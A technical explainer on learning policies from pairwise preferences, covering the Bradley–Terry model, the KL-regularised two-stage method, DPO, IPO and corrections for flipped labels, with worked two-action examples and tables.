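# Learning policies from partial or contradictory pairwise preferences over actions

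## Comparisons, scores and the reference policy

Preference-based training is a family of machine-learning methods that turn judgements such as "this one is better than that one" into a policy, a rule that gives every available action a probability in each situation. The approach suits tasks where people struggle to express what they want as a formula but can easily tell which of two attempts they prefer. It is a standard step in training the language models behind chat assistants.

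Given a situation and a finite list of actions, a rater sees two of the actions and picks one. Each pick is a comparison, written (a, b) with the winner first. A training method takes a collection of comparisons and returns a policy.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through an everyday example, a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of the same product. The actions are the four versions, and a policy would be a rule for which version to serve.

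| Winner | over 1 | over 2 | over 3 | over 4 | all wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | – | 28 | 15 | 23 | 66 |
| Version 2 | 112 | – | 46 | 47 | 205 |
| Version 3 | 39 | 17 | – | not asked | 56 |
| Version 4 | 34 | 11 | not asked | – | 45 |

For a language model, the situation is a prompt and an action is a complete response. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained on 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, collected by the AI company Anthropic. Each dialogue ends in two candidate responses and a label for the one the rater preferred. Each dialogue therefore has only one label, compared with 140 judgements on a single pair in the taste test, and the possible actions are all the texts the model could write.

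*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) points out that a rater who compares single steps of a longer task has to guess where each step will eventually lead. Treating the whole response as one action also removes this difficulty.

### What can go wrong with the comparisons

The data are easier to understand as a graph, with a dot for each action and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Real data have four kinds of problems, and each looks different in the graph.

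Sometimes raters judge the same pair both ways, so arrows run in both directions between two dots. Version 2, for example, beat version 1 in 112 judgements and lost in 28. One person's judgement may waver, or different people may want different things, and you can't tell which from the counts alone. Bradley's chapter has a small example of people wanting different things. Two judges each compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times per pair. The first judge picked diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second picked it in seven. Added together, the three diets have 8, 12 and 10 wins, which looks like near-indifference and hides the disagreement. Bradley's test for a shared preference is not significant (a chi-square of 1.07 on two degrees of freedom), but his test for disagreement between the judges gives 8.30, well above the usual 5% threshold of 5.99.

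A cycle is a closed loop of preferences, such as a over b, b over c, and c over a. Cycles can arise by chance. A rater who tosses a coin for each of three pairs produces one a quarter of the time. Cycles can also be stable. According to Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, accuracy might decide one comparison between responses and tone might decide the next.

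There is a gap between two dots if nobody was asked to compare them, as with versions 3 and 4, or if somebody was asked but gave no usable answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Raters could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded the first of these answers as half a win for each clip and discarded the second, so the resulting data do not distinguish pairs that raters could not compare from pairs they were never shown.

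Finally, some actions never appear in any comparison. A fifth version of the product that nobody tasted is a dot without arrows, and so is nearly every possible response from a language model. Researchers use "coverage" to mean the extent to which the compared actions include those the trained policy may choose.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to get one ordering out of all this is to give each action a single number, its score, and to predict comparisons from differences in score. (Papers on language models call the score a reward.) The most popular version goes back to Zermelo, who devised it for chess in the late 1920s. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace its later uses from wine tasting to language models. With s(a) for the score of action a, the model is

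P(a beats b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1.39 gives 0.8 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding ten to every score changes none of them.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the odds of preferring a to b, times the odds of preferring b to c, equal the odds of preferring a to c. Hamilton and colleagues restate this condition as requiring that, for any three actions, a cycle of preferences is exactly as probable in one direction as in the other. Raters who follow the model can therefore produce a cycle by chance, but no set of scores can represent a population that reliably prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

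To fit the scores, one minimises the log-loss over the recorded comparisons, with w for the winner and l for the loser of each:

L(s) = − Σ log σ(s(w) − s(l)).

A comparison adds little to the loss if the scores already predicted its outcome and a lot if they confidently predicted the opposite. Setting the loss's derivative to zero shows that each action's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number of wins. Newman (2022) derives this condition in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* while developing a faster fitting procedure. It implies that, for a given set of pairs and number of comparisons per pair, the scores depend only on each action's total wins, not on which actions it beat.

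For the taste test, Bradley reports the fit as "worths", which are the values of exp(s) scaled to add up to one: 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143 for versions 1 to 4. These imply that version 2 beats version 1 about 83% of the time, compared with 80% in the data. They also imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time, although no taster compared the two. Bradley tests the model against the raw counts and finds a chi-square of 2.02 on two degrees of freedom, which is no evidence against the model.

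He adds that in his experience of food and consumer testing the model usually fits well, and that when it fails, one item often has a characteristic the others lack. Raheja and Pochhi say that for language models its assumptions fail in practice. Both views can be right, because two answers to an open question can differ in dozens of ways, far more than versions of one product do.

A best fit doesn't always exist. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states that finite best-fitting scores exist, and are unique up to a shared constant, if and only if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that you can get from any dot to any other by following arrows. If versions 2 and 3 had won every comparison with versions 1 and 4, all arrows between the two groups would run one way. As Bradley describes, the fit would then push the groups' scores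 apart without limit, because every increase in the gap lowers the loss a little.

Contradictory judgements keep the scores finite, so a perfectly consistent set of comparisons has no finite fit. In practice, people add something to limit the scores. Newman puts a prior on them. Christiano and colleagues penalise large network weights and assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted probability at 95%.

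### Scores into a policy

Given scores, the obvious policy is to choose the top-scoring action every time. The two-stage method that became standard for language models stops short of that. Its first stage fits the scores. Its second stage looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a) s(a) − τ KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

π₀ is the reference policy, meaning the policy before preference training (papers mostly write it as π_ref). For a language model, it is usually the model after training on example answers. The KL divergence measures how far π is from π₀ and is zero only if they are equal. The regularisation parameter τ is a positive number that sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Christiano and colleagues did not use this penalty in 2017. Rafailov and colleagues say it is needed because the fitted scores are accurate only for responses like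 those the raters saw, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The best policy has a closed form. Define

q(a) = π₀(a) exp(s(a)/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(b) exp(s(b)/τ),

where Z is just the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(a) = τ log(q(a)/π₀(a)) + τ log Z. Put the right-hand side in place of s(a) in J, and the terms with π₀ cancel:

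J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only at π = q, so q is the unique best policy. It equals the reference probability times exp(score/τ), divided by the normalising constant Z. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the proof for a finite list of actions. You could compute q by hand for four versions of a product, but for a language model Z is a sum over every possible response, so engineers approximate q with reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

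With two actions the closed form is easiest to read as odds:

q(a)/q(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((s(a) − s(b))/τ).

When the score gap is log 4 (about 1.39), raters pick a four times out of five. The odds of a then rise by a factor of 4^(1/τ).

| τ | probability of a, starting from 0.5 | probability of a, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| towards infinity | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
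| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| towards zero | 1 | 1 |

As τ goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and the policy approaches the reference. As τ goes to zero, the probability of the higher-scoring action goes to one, however small its probability under the reference, provided it is not zero. An action with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability for every τ. If the scores are equal, the policy equals the reference for every τ. Both limits assume that the score gap is finite.

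In the row for τ = 1, a policy that starts from an even split chooses a exactly as often as raters prefer it. Similarly, in the taste test, a policy with a uniform reference and τ = 1 serves the four versions in proportion to their worths, at 11%, 52%, 23% and 14%. Halving τ squares the worths before rescaling and gives 3%, 76%, 15% and 6%.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues observed that the closed form also runs backwards. If every set of scores has a best policy, then a policy can stand in for a set of scores. The rearranged form above already expresses the score through the policy, and in the difference between two actions the troublesome Z cancels:

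s(a) − s(b) = τ [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))].

The expression in square brackets is the log-ratio gap, h(a, b). It measures how much the policy has changed the log-odds of a against b relative to the reference. It is zero for every pair when π = π₀, and it adds up along chains, so that h(a, b) + h(b, c) = h(a, c). Substituting τh for the score difference in the Bradley–Terry log-loss gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

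L(π) = − Σ log σ(τ h(w, l)).

Training now adjusts the policy directly until the loss stops falling, without a separate scoring model or reinforcement learning. Each comparison raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight proportional to σ(−τh). This weight is large when the policy has the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the gap widens in the winner's favor, but it never reaches zero.

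The substitution is valid under three conditions. The reference policy must give every action a positive probability, or the logarithms are undefined. The learned policy must be able to represent any distribution over actions, which a neural network shared across thousands of prompts can only approximate. The best-fitting scores must also be finite.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that if the log-loss has a finite minimum, DPO and the two-stage method produce the same policy whether or not raters behave as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If raters do not, that policy is a worse summary of what they want.

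The DPO loss also has no explicit KL penalty. In the two-stage objective, τ weights that penalty, but in DPO it only multiplies the log-ratio gap. Raheja and Pochhi describe the regularisation in DPO as implicit, in force at the optimum but not during optimisation. If there is no finite optimum, it is not obvious what effect τ still has.

Notation varies between papers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ for the regularisation parameter. Rafailov and colleagues write β and call it a temperature in their code, where it defaults to 0.1. (It is unrelated to the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a finished model picks its words.) Raheja and Pochhi also use β, but switch to λ when they add an explicit KL penalty to a DPO loss. In each case, a large value keeps the policy close to the reference. Some symbols also have unrelated meanings in other papers. Newman uses π for the strength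 of a chess player, and Wirth and colleagues use τ for a sequence of states and actions.

Four methods are worth comparing on defective data. The two-stage method fits Bradley–Terry scores and then maximises the expected score minus τ times the KL divergence. DPO fits the same model with scores derived from the policy itself. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, replaces the log-loss with a squared error that pulls the log-ratio gap of each compared pair towards the finite target 1/(2τ). The fourth method treats the comparisons as a game and, without using scores, looks for an equilibrium policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

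## Two actions, one always preferred

The simplest dataset for comparing the methods has two actions, a and b, and one or more labels that all favour a. Suppose the reference policy picks each action half the time. DPO's exact solution picks a every time for any τ, even though you would expect a large τ to keep the probability of a close to 0.5 and a small τ to let it rise to nearly 1.

### No finite score gap fits

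With two actions, the log-loss depends only on the score gap d = s(a) − s(b), and each comparison adds −log σ(d). This term is 0.69 at d = 0, 0.31 at d = 1, 0.049 at d = 3 and 0.007 at d = 5. It keeps falling as d grows, so no finite gap minimizes the loss, as with any one-way split in the graph.

DPO replaces d with τh(a, b). For any fixed τ, the loss keeps falling as h grows, and an infinite h means that b has probability zero. The reference policy also has no effect on the exact solution, which always picks a even if the reference policy picks it only 1% of the time.

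A large τ pulls the policy back toward the reference only if the score gap d is finite. Fitting the preferences exactly sends d to infinity, and no finite τ fixed in advance can offset that.

Always picking a is the equilibrium policy when you treat the comparisons as a game, because any policy that sometimes picks b loses to it more than half the time. It is also the policy you want as τ goes to zero, if a really is better for everyone. The problem is getting the same policy at τ = 10.

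### Small samples often agree by chance

The labels can be unanimous even when raters disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make this point with an example in which 80% of raters prefer a. Three independent labels then all favour a with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. When they do, the fit treats the preference as certain.

| Labels on the pair | all favour a | all favour b | some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
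| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.0003 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.11 | below 0.000001 | 0.89 |

With a single label, one action is always preferred, and a fifth of the time it is the action most people like less. In those cases, DPO's exact solution never picks the action most people prefer. More labels help only if they include the minority preference. If 99% of raters prefer a, a hundred labels are still unanimous 37% of the time.

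Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the DPO solution moves between the reference policy and the single best action as τ varies, provided every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Datasets with one label per prompt, including some public ones for language models, break this condition because the recorded preference proportion is always 1. The exact DPO solution then does not depend on the reference policy for any positive τ. Their corresponding result for IPO does not need the condition.

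### A more general objective

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how the training objective converts preference probabilities into scores. They write down a family of objectives that leaves the conversion open. Let Ψ be any function that never decreases, and let μ be the comparison distribution, from which the opposing action is drawn at random. Define

g(a) = Σ μ(b) Ψ(P(a beats b)),

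with the sum over all opponents b, and choose the policy that maximises

Σ π(a) g(a) − τ KL(π ‖ π₀).

This is the two-stage objective with g in place of the score, so the same closed form applies: π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) exp(g(a)/τ).

If Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ(P(a beats b)) = s(a) − s(b). Averaging over opponents gives s(a) minus a constant that does not affect the policy. This choice of Ψ therefore gives the same policy as the two-stage method and DPO.

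The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.9975 adds as much to the objective as raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. At a probability of 1 the log-odds are infinite, and a finite KL penalty cannot balance them.

IPO is named after the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which makes g(a) the average win rate of a against opponents drawn from μ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 1, and the log-ratio gap of the best policy is at most 1/τ. The objective also makes sense without the Bradley–Terry model, because an action has an average win rate even if the preferences are cyclic.

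If a is preferred to b in every label and μ is uniform, a is compared with itself half the time, which counts as a win rate of 0.5, and with b the other half, where its win rate is 1. Its average win rate is 0.75, and that of b is 0.25.

### Deriving the IPO loss

You could estimate the win rates and then run reinforcement learning on them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead look for a loss that uses the comparisons directly, as DPO does. With g as the average win rate, the closed form gives the log-ratio gap of the best policy for every pair:

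h(a, b) = (g(a) − g(b)) / τ.

Any policy that satisfies this equation for every pair is the best policy, so one can search for it by minimising the squared error over pairs drawn from μ:

E[(h(a, b) − (g(a) − g(b))/τ)²].

The win rates are unknown. The data contain only single labels. Write I(a, b) = 1 if the rater preferred a and 0 if the rater preferred b, and put the label where the difference in win rates was:

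E[(h(a, b) − I(a, b)/τ)²].

This works even though I(a, b) is always 1 for our pair and the difference in win rates is 0.5, because the two losses differ only by a constant when averaged over all pairs in both orders.

To see why, write h(a, b) = f(a) − f(b), where f(a) = log(π(a)/π₀(a)), and expand both squares. The h² terms are identical, and the terms without π don't affect which π minimizes the loss, so only the products of h with the target remain. In the version with labels, f(a) multiplies I(a, b), which averages to g(a) over b. −f(b) multiplies the same label, which averages over a to 1 − g(b), the chance that b loses. Since a and b come from the same distribution, the total is E[f(a)(2g(a) − 1)]. The version with win rates has the same total because the average win rate over actions drawn from μ is one half.

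The last step is to count each recorded comparison in both orders, once as (w, l) with label 1 and once as (l, w) with label 0. Reversing the order only flips the sign of h, so with h short for h(w, l) the two terms average to

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The final term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

L(π) = Σ (h(w, l) − 1/(2τ))².

The target 1/(2τ) is the midpoint between 1/τ, the target for the winner-first order, and 0, the target for the reverse order. The minimum is unique if the comparison distribution covers exactly the actions that the reference policy can choose.

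### IPO on the unanimous pair

In every comparison in the dataset, a is preferred to b, so the loss is zero when h(a, b) = 1/(2τ). With a uniform reference policy, the learned policy then chooses a with probability σ(1/(2τ)).

| τ | DPO, exact solution | IPO, starting from 0.5 | IPO, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards infinity | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
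| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| towards zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With IPO, the result again depends on the reference policy, and changing τ can move it anywhere from the reference policy to always choosing a. If the gap overshoots its target during training, the IPO loss rises, so the next steps lower the probability of a. Minimizing the DPO loss on this dataset never lowers that probability.

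IPO is also less affected by an unlucky sample. If 80% of raters truly prefer a, the average win rates are 0.65 and 0.35, and at τ = 1 the best policy under the identity objective picks a 57% of the time. If the sample has only three labels and all of them favour a, IPO picks a 62% of the time, while DPO's probability of picking a rises from 80% to 100%. If the sample has a single label and it favours b, IPO still picks a 38% of the time, while DPO never picks it.

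At τ = 1, IPO picks b 38% of the time although no rater preferred it, so a user who trusts the labels needs a much smaller τ. With unanimous labels and a uniform reference, IPO picks a with probability 0.8 when τ is about 0.36. IPO's τ is also on a different scale from DPO's β, which Hu and colleagues stress when they set τ for their experiments.

IPO also gives the same policy for three unanimous labels as for three thousand, because the target gap depends only on τ. A statistician would want to move further from the reference policy with three thousand labels.

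### Why a separate scoring model may suffer less

The two-stage method fits the same Bradley–Terry model, so an exact fit would also give an infinite score gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it handles this case better than DPO in practice because nobody fits the scoring model exactly. Even when every label favors the same action, training ends with finite scores, so the KL penalty in the second stage can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. DPO has no separate scoring model and so lacks this protection.

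For example, if a penalty of d²/2 is added to the log-loss of three unanimous labels, the total is lowest at a gap of d ≈ 0.88. The second stage then gives action a a probability of 0.52 at τ = 10, 0.71 at τ = 1 and above 0.999 at τ = 0.1. With 300 unanimous labels and the same penalty, the gap that minimises the total rises to about 4.2, and the probability at τ = 10 rises to 0.60. A penalised score therefore depends on the amount of evidence, unlike the IPO target.

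Christiano and colleagues used two safeguards. One of them, assuming that answers are occasionally random, would not be enough by itself when the labels are unanimous, because the loss still falls as the gap grows, although towards a higher floor.

This is compatible with the proof by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that DPO and the two-stage method share an optimum whenever a finite Bradley–Terry fit exists. The proof uses the fact that the log-loss of any set of scores equals the DPO loss of the best policy for those scores, and that every policy with positive probabilities is the best policy for some set of scores. If either method could achieve a lower loss, so could the other. But the argument compares minima, and with unanimous labels the loss has no minimum, so the outcome depends on when training stops and on what else limits it.

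If you stopped training both methods when they predicted a 99% preference for a, d and τh would both be about 4.6 and the policies would be identical. So the protection comes from how people train scoring models, and DPO could in principle have it too. The size of the protection is also unclear, because the experiments by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compare DPO only with IPO.

### When DPO and the two-stage method agree

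Later work has supplied the missing conditions. One way to guarantee a finite optimum is to limit the scores in advance. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that the two methods still have the same optimal solutions when scores are limited to between −R and R and DPO is restricted to the matching range of policies. On the unanimous pair, both methods would then stop at the edge of the range, with a score gap of 2R. For R = 1 and a uniform reference, a gets probability 0.55 at τ = 10 and 0.88 at τ = 1. With this limit, τ affects the learned policy again, but someone has to choose R.

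The policy must still be flexible enough to represent the closed-form solution, which *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) identifies as the key assumption in DPO's design. This assumption holds automatically when there are two actions and their probabilities can be chosen freely.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes what happens when a network cannot express scores that match the true preferences exactly. DPO then picks the expressible scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Changing the number of comparisons per pair can therefore change which scores DPO picks, even when the raters' preferences stay the same.

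The DPO loss can also be derived from more than one optimization problem. In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) derive it from one in which the KL constraint covers only the responses in the dataset. If there are only two actions and both are in the data, this constraint covers every action, but for a language model it leaves out nearly every possible response.

One result is harder to accept as stated, because it adds a condition that the shared-optimum proof does not need. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the reference policy does not disfavour any winner too strongly. In the notation used here, log(π₀(w)/π₀(l)) must exceed −(s(w) − s(l))/τ for every comparison. Equivalently, the best policy under the two-stage objective must pick the winner more often than the loser.

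Two actions, a and b, are enough to test the condition. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a, so that the score gap is log 4, set τ = 1, and let the reference policy give a a probability of 10%. The odds of a under the reference are then 1 to 9, so the condition fails. The two-stage method multiplies these odds by 4, which gives a a probability of 0.31. With labels in the true proportions, the DPO loss is lowest when h(a, b) = log 4, which gives the same policy, so the two methods agree even though the condition fails.

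With unanimous labels and no limit on the scores, DPO drives the probability of a to one, whether or not the condition holds. In both cases, the result depends on whether a finite fit exists.

Part of their argument still holds. The shared solution in the example picks b more often than a, although 80% of raters prefer a, because the reference favoured b so strongly. A DPO run can also lower its loss while the policy still favours the losing action, as when every label favours a and its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Yang and colleagues warn that training can get stuck in this region because the gradient weakens. In the two-action case it weakens only moderately. At τ = 1, the weight on each comparison falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.1 when the policy reaches an even split.

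### Early stopping as a hidden regulariser

Exact DPO ignores τ on one-sided labels, but people who train with it find that τ makes a difference. Hu and colleagues attribute this to implicit constraints in training, which Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) analyze in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*. Real training runs end early, and many use weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at each step. Kong and colleagues argue that such constraints obscure the claimed equivalence between DPO and the two-stage method, because the derivation assumes an unconstrained optimum. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, makes the stronger claim that the step from scores to policies no longer strictly holds under such constraints.

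For two actions one can calculate what stopping early does. Start from a uniform reference, give each action one adjustable number (its log-probability up to a constant), and run plain gradient descent in very small steps on the loss for one comparison. Let t be the number of steps times the step size. The quantity u = τh then follows

u + exp(u) = 1 + 2τ²t,

and the probability of a is σ(u/τ).

| t | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
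|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.9996 | 0.995 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 0.81 |
| without end | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From t = 100 onwards, a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference, as intended. All three columns approach 1, but at τ = 10 the value doesn't reach 0.99 until t is about 4.5 × 10¹⁷. No one trains for that long, so in practice τ appears to work.

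The first row shows how unreliable this is. After very little training, the policy with the smallest τ is the closest to the reference, because the initial gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to τ. The stopping time and τ therefore determine the strength of regularisation together, and whoever stops the run may not realise this. Optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as Adam, would give different numbers. IPO does not require stopping at the right time. Under the same procedure, its log-ratio gap covers 98% of the distance to the target by t = 1 and stays near the target with further training.

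Early stopping also applies the same stopping point to every pair in the dataset. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) studies a simplified language model that depends only on word counts. When the winning and losing responses are similar, DPO training can move probability away from both and onto other texts. Stopping early limits this shift but underfits the policy on pairs whose responses differ more. Kong and colleagues therefore re-derive DPO as a Gaussian estimation problem, a justification that remains valid when training is constrained.

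## One pair of actions labelled both ways

The infinite score gap disappears as soon as one label goes the other way. Suppose a beat b in a share p of the labels, with p strictly between 0 and 1. Writing h for h(a, b), the average DPO loss per label is

−p log σ(τh) − (1 − p) log σ(−τh).

Its derivative with respect to h is τ(σ(τh) − p), which is zero when the predicted preference σ(τh) equals the recorded share p. Then τh = log(p/(1 − p)), so DPO multiplies the reference odds of a against b by

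exp(h) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ).

The two-stage method with an exact fit does the same. IPO pulls h towards 1/(2τ) for each label that favours a and −1/(2τ) for each label that favours b. The squared error is lowest at the weighted average of these targets, h = (2p − 1)/(2τ), so IPO multiplies the reference odds by exp((2p − 1)/(2τ)).

| Share for a | DPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
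|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.11 | 58 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.35 | about 1 million | 20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.63 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.65 | infinite | 148 |

With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, if 80% of labels prefer a to b, DPO gives b a probability of about one in a million, while IPO gives it about 5%. If the labels all prefer a, DPO multiplies the odds of a over b by an infinite factor. Changing one label in a hundred to prefer b makes that factor finite but changes IPO's factor only slightly.

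When raters split evenly between two actions, both methods keep the reference policy's odds, so a thousand evenly split labels have the same effect as none. If the reference policy picks a 90% of the time, the trained policy also picks a 90% of the time. It doesn't move to picking each action half the time, because the objective isn't to match the raters' split.

Neither formula depends on the number of labels, although the share p is only an estimate. With 500 labels and p = 0.8, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.11. At τ = 0.1, DPO multiplies that error by ten, so one standard error changes its factor of a million about threefold in either direction. The corresponding change in IPO's factor of 20 is about 20%.

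### Correcting for mislabelled pairs

Some of the labels for b may be mistakes. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the standard model of such mistakes, in which each recorded label is the reverse of the true one with a fixed probability ε below one half, the flip rate. If a share q of the true preferences favours a, the recorded share is

p = ε + (1 − 2ε)q, or equivalently 2p − 1 = (1 − 2ε)(2q − 1).

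Random flips move the share towards one half but never past it. For IPO, they have exactly the same effect as a larger τ. With a flip rate of 20%, IPO at τ = 0.6 learns the policy it would have learned from clean labels at τ = 1. DPO loses more when the true preference is strong. If q = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, the recorded share is 0.77, and at τ = 1 the factor drops from 19 to 3.3.

The oldest correction is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell called conservative DPO in a 2023 note. It treats every label as right with probability 1 − ε. For a label that favours a, the loss becomes

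−(1 − ε) log σ(τh) − ε log σ(−τh).

This works well on unanimous labels, because the predicted preference now stops at 1 − ε, so the score gap is finite and τ has an effect again. It's an odd choice for labels that already contain flips, because the loss is lowest when the predicted preference is ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which applies the flips a second time. In the example, the recorded 0.77 becomes 0.66 and the factor falls to 2.0, even further from 19.

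Chowdhury and colleagues want a loss whose average over the flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. With ℓ(h) = −log σ(τh), their solution for a label that favours a is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(h) − ε ℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

This method is called robust DPO, or rDPO. On a single pair, its loss is lowest when the predicted preference equals (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is the true share q. In the example q is 0.95, so the factor is again 0.95/0.05 = 19.

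The minus sign causes trouble when the labels are more unanimous than the assumed flip rate allows. If p exceeds 1 − ε, the formula gives a probability above 1, and the loss falls without limit as h grows. (The DPO loss levels off at zero.) This always happens when a pair has a single label. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the weight on each comparison in the gradient is DPO's weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2 the weight never falls below a third, so training keeps widening the gap, however large it already is. Their guarantees avoid this by assuming that the policy's scores are bounded.

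Under that assumption, and if the reference policy covers the relevant actions well, they find that flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the bound on the estimation error by 1/(1 − 2ε). By this bound, rDPO needs about 2.8 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy when 20% of them are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

A third option is to write down the probability of the recorded label, flips included, and minimise

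−log[(1 − ε) σ(τh) + ε σ(−τh)].

Christiano and colleagues made a similar assumption, that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%. Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that this loss is biased, meaning that its average differs from the clean DPO loss. On one pair, however, the loss is still lowest in the right place, where the predicted preference equals q.

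| Loss, with τ = 1 and an assumed flip rate of 0.2 | 77% of labels favour a | all labels favour a |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.3 | infinite |
| Label smoothing | 2.0 | 4 |
| rDPO | 19 | infinite, and the loss has no lower limit |
| Probability with flips | 19 | infinite |
| IPO, no correction | 1.3 | 1.6 |

All of this depends on knowing the flip rate ε. If the true rate is 0.2, rDPO gives a factor of 5.2 when the user assumes 0.1, and an infinite factor when the user assumes 0.23 or more. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tuning the rate by cross-validation.

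### Estimating how reliable each rater is

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the error rate during training instead. It gives each rater k a reliability η, the probability that the rater's label matches the preference an error-free rating would show. Training alternates between the two steps of expectation-maximisation.

In the first step, each label gets a confidence w, the probability that it is correct given what the policy currently predicts. If the policy gives the recorded preference a probability m, then

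w = mη / (mη + (1 − m)(1 − η)).

In the second step, the policy trains on the recorded label with weight w and on its reverse with weight 1 − w. Each rater's reliability also moves towards the average confidence of that rater's labels.

For a rater with η = 0.9, the confidence w is 0.9 when the policy gives the recorded preference a 50% chance (m = 0.5), and the method behaves like label smoothing. When the policy gives the recorded preference only a 10% chance, w falls to 0.5. In the DPO version, the strength of the push towards the recorded label is w − m, which is 0.4 in this case, compared with 0.9 in ordinary DPO. At m = 0.01, the push is 0.07, compared with 0.99. Under the method's formulas, w is always larger than m when η is above one half, so the update gets weaker but does not reverse direction, although Cao and colleagues write that it does for noisy labels.

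They prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones, provided the policy's predictions already match the true preferences and aren't all one half. The first condition does a lot of work. On a single pair where 80% of the labels favour a, and with one shared reliability, these three explanations fit the data equally well:

| Reliability | True preference for a | DPO-style factor at τ = 1 |
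|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 1 | infinite |

More labels on the same pair can't resolve the choice between them, so the method has to infer the answer from other pairs, using a network that generalises across prompts.

### Experiments with flipped labels

The corrections do best when the flips follow the assumed model. Chowdhury and colleagues trained gpt2-large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier providing the true score. They used 10,000 comparisons and flipped each label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps, DPO had an average score of 0.99 on clean labels and 0.88 on flipped labels. On the flipped labels, rDPO scored 0.99, label smoothing 0.83 and IPO 0.82. Label smoothing did worse than no correction, which fits the calculation above. The two-stage method scored 0.78 without a correction and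 0.94 when the scoring model was trained with the unbiased loss.

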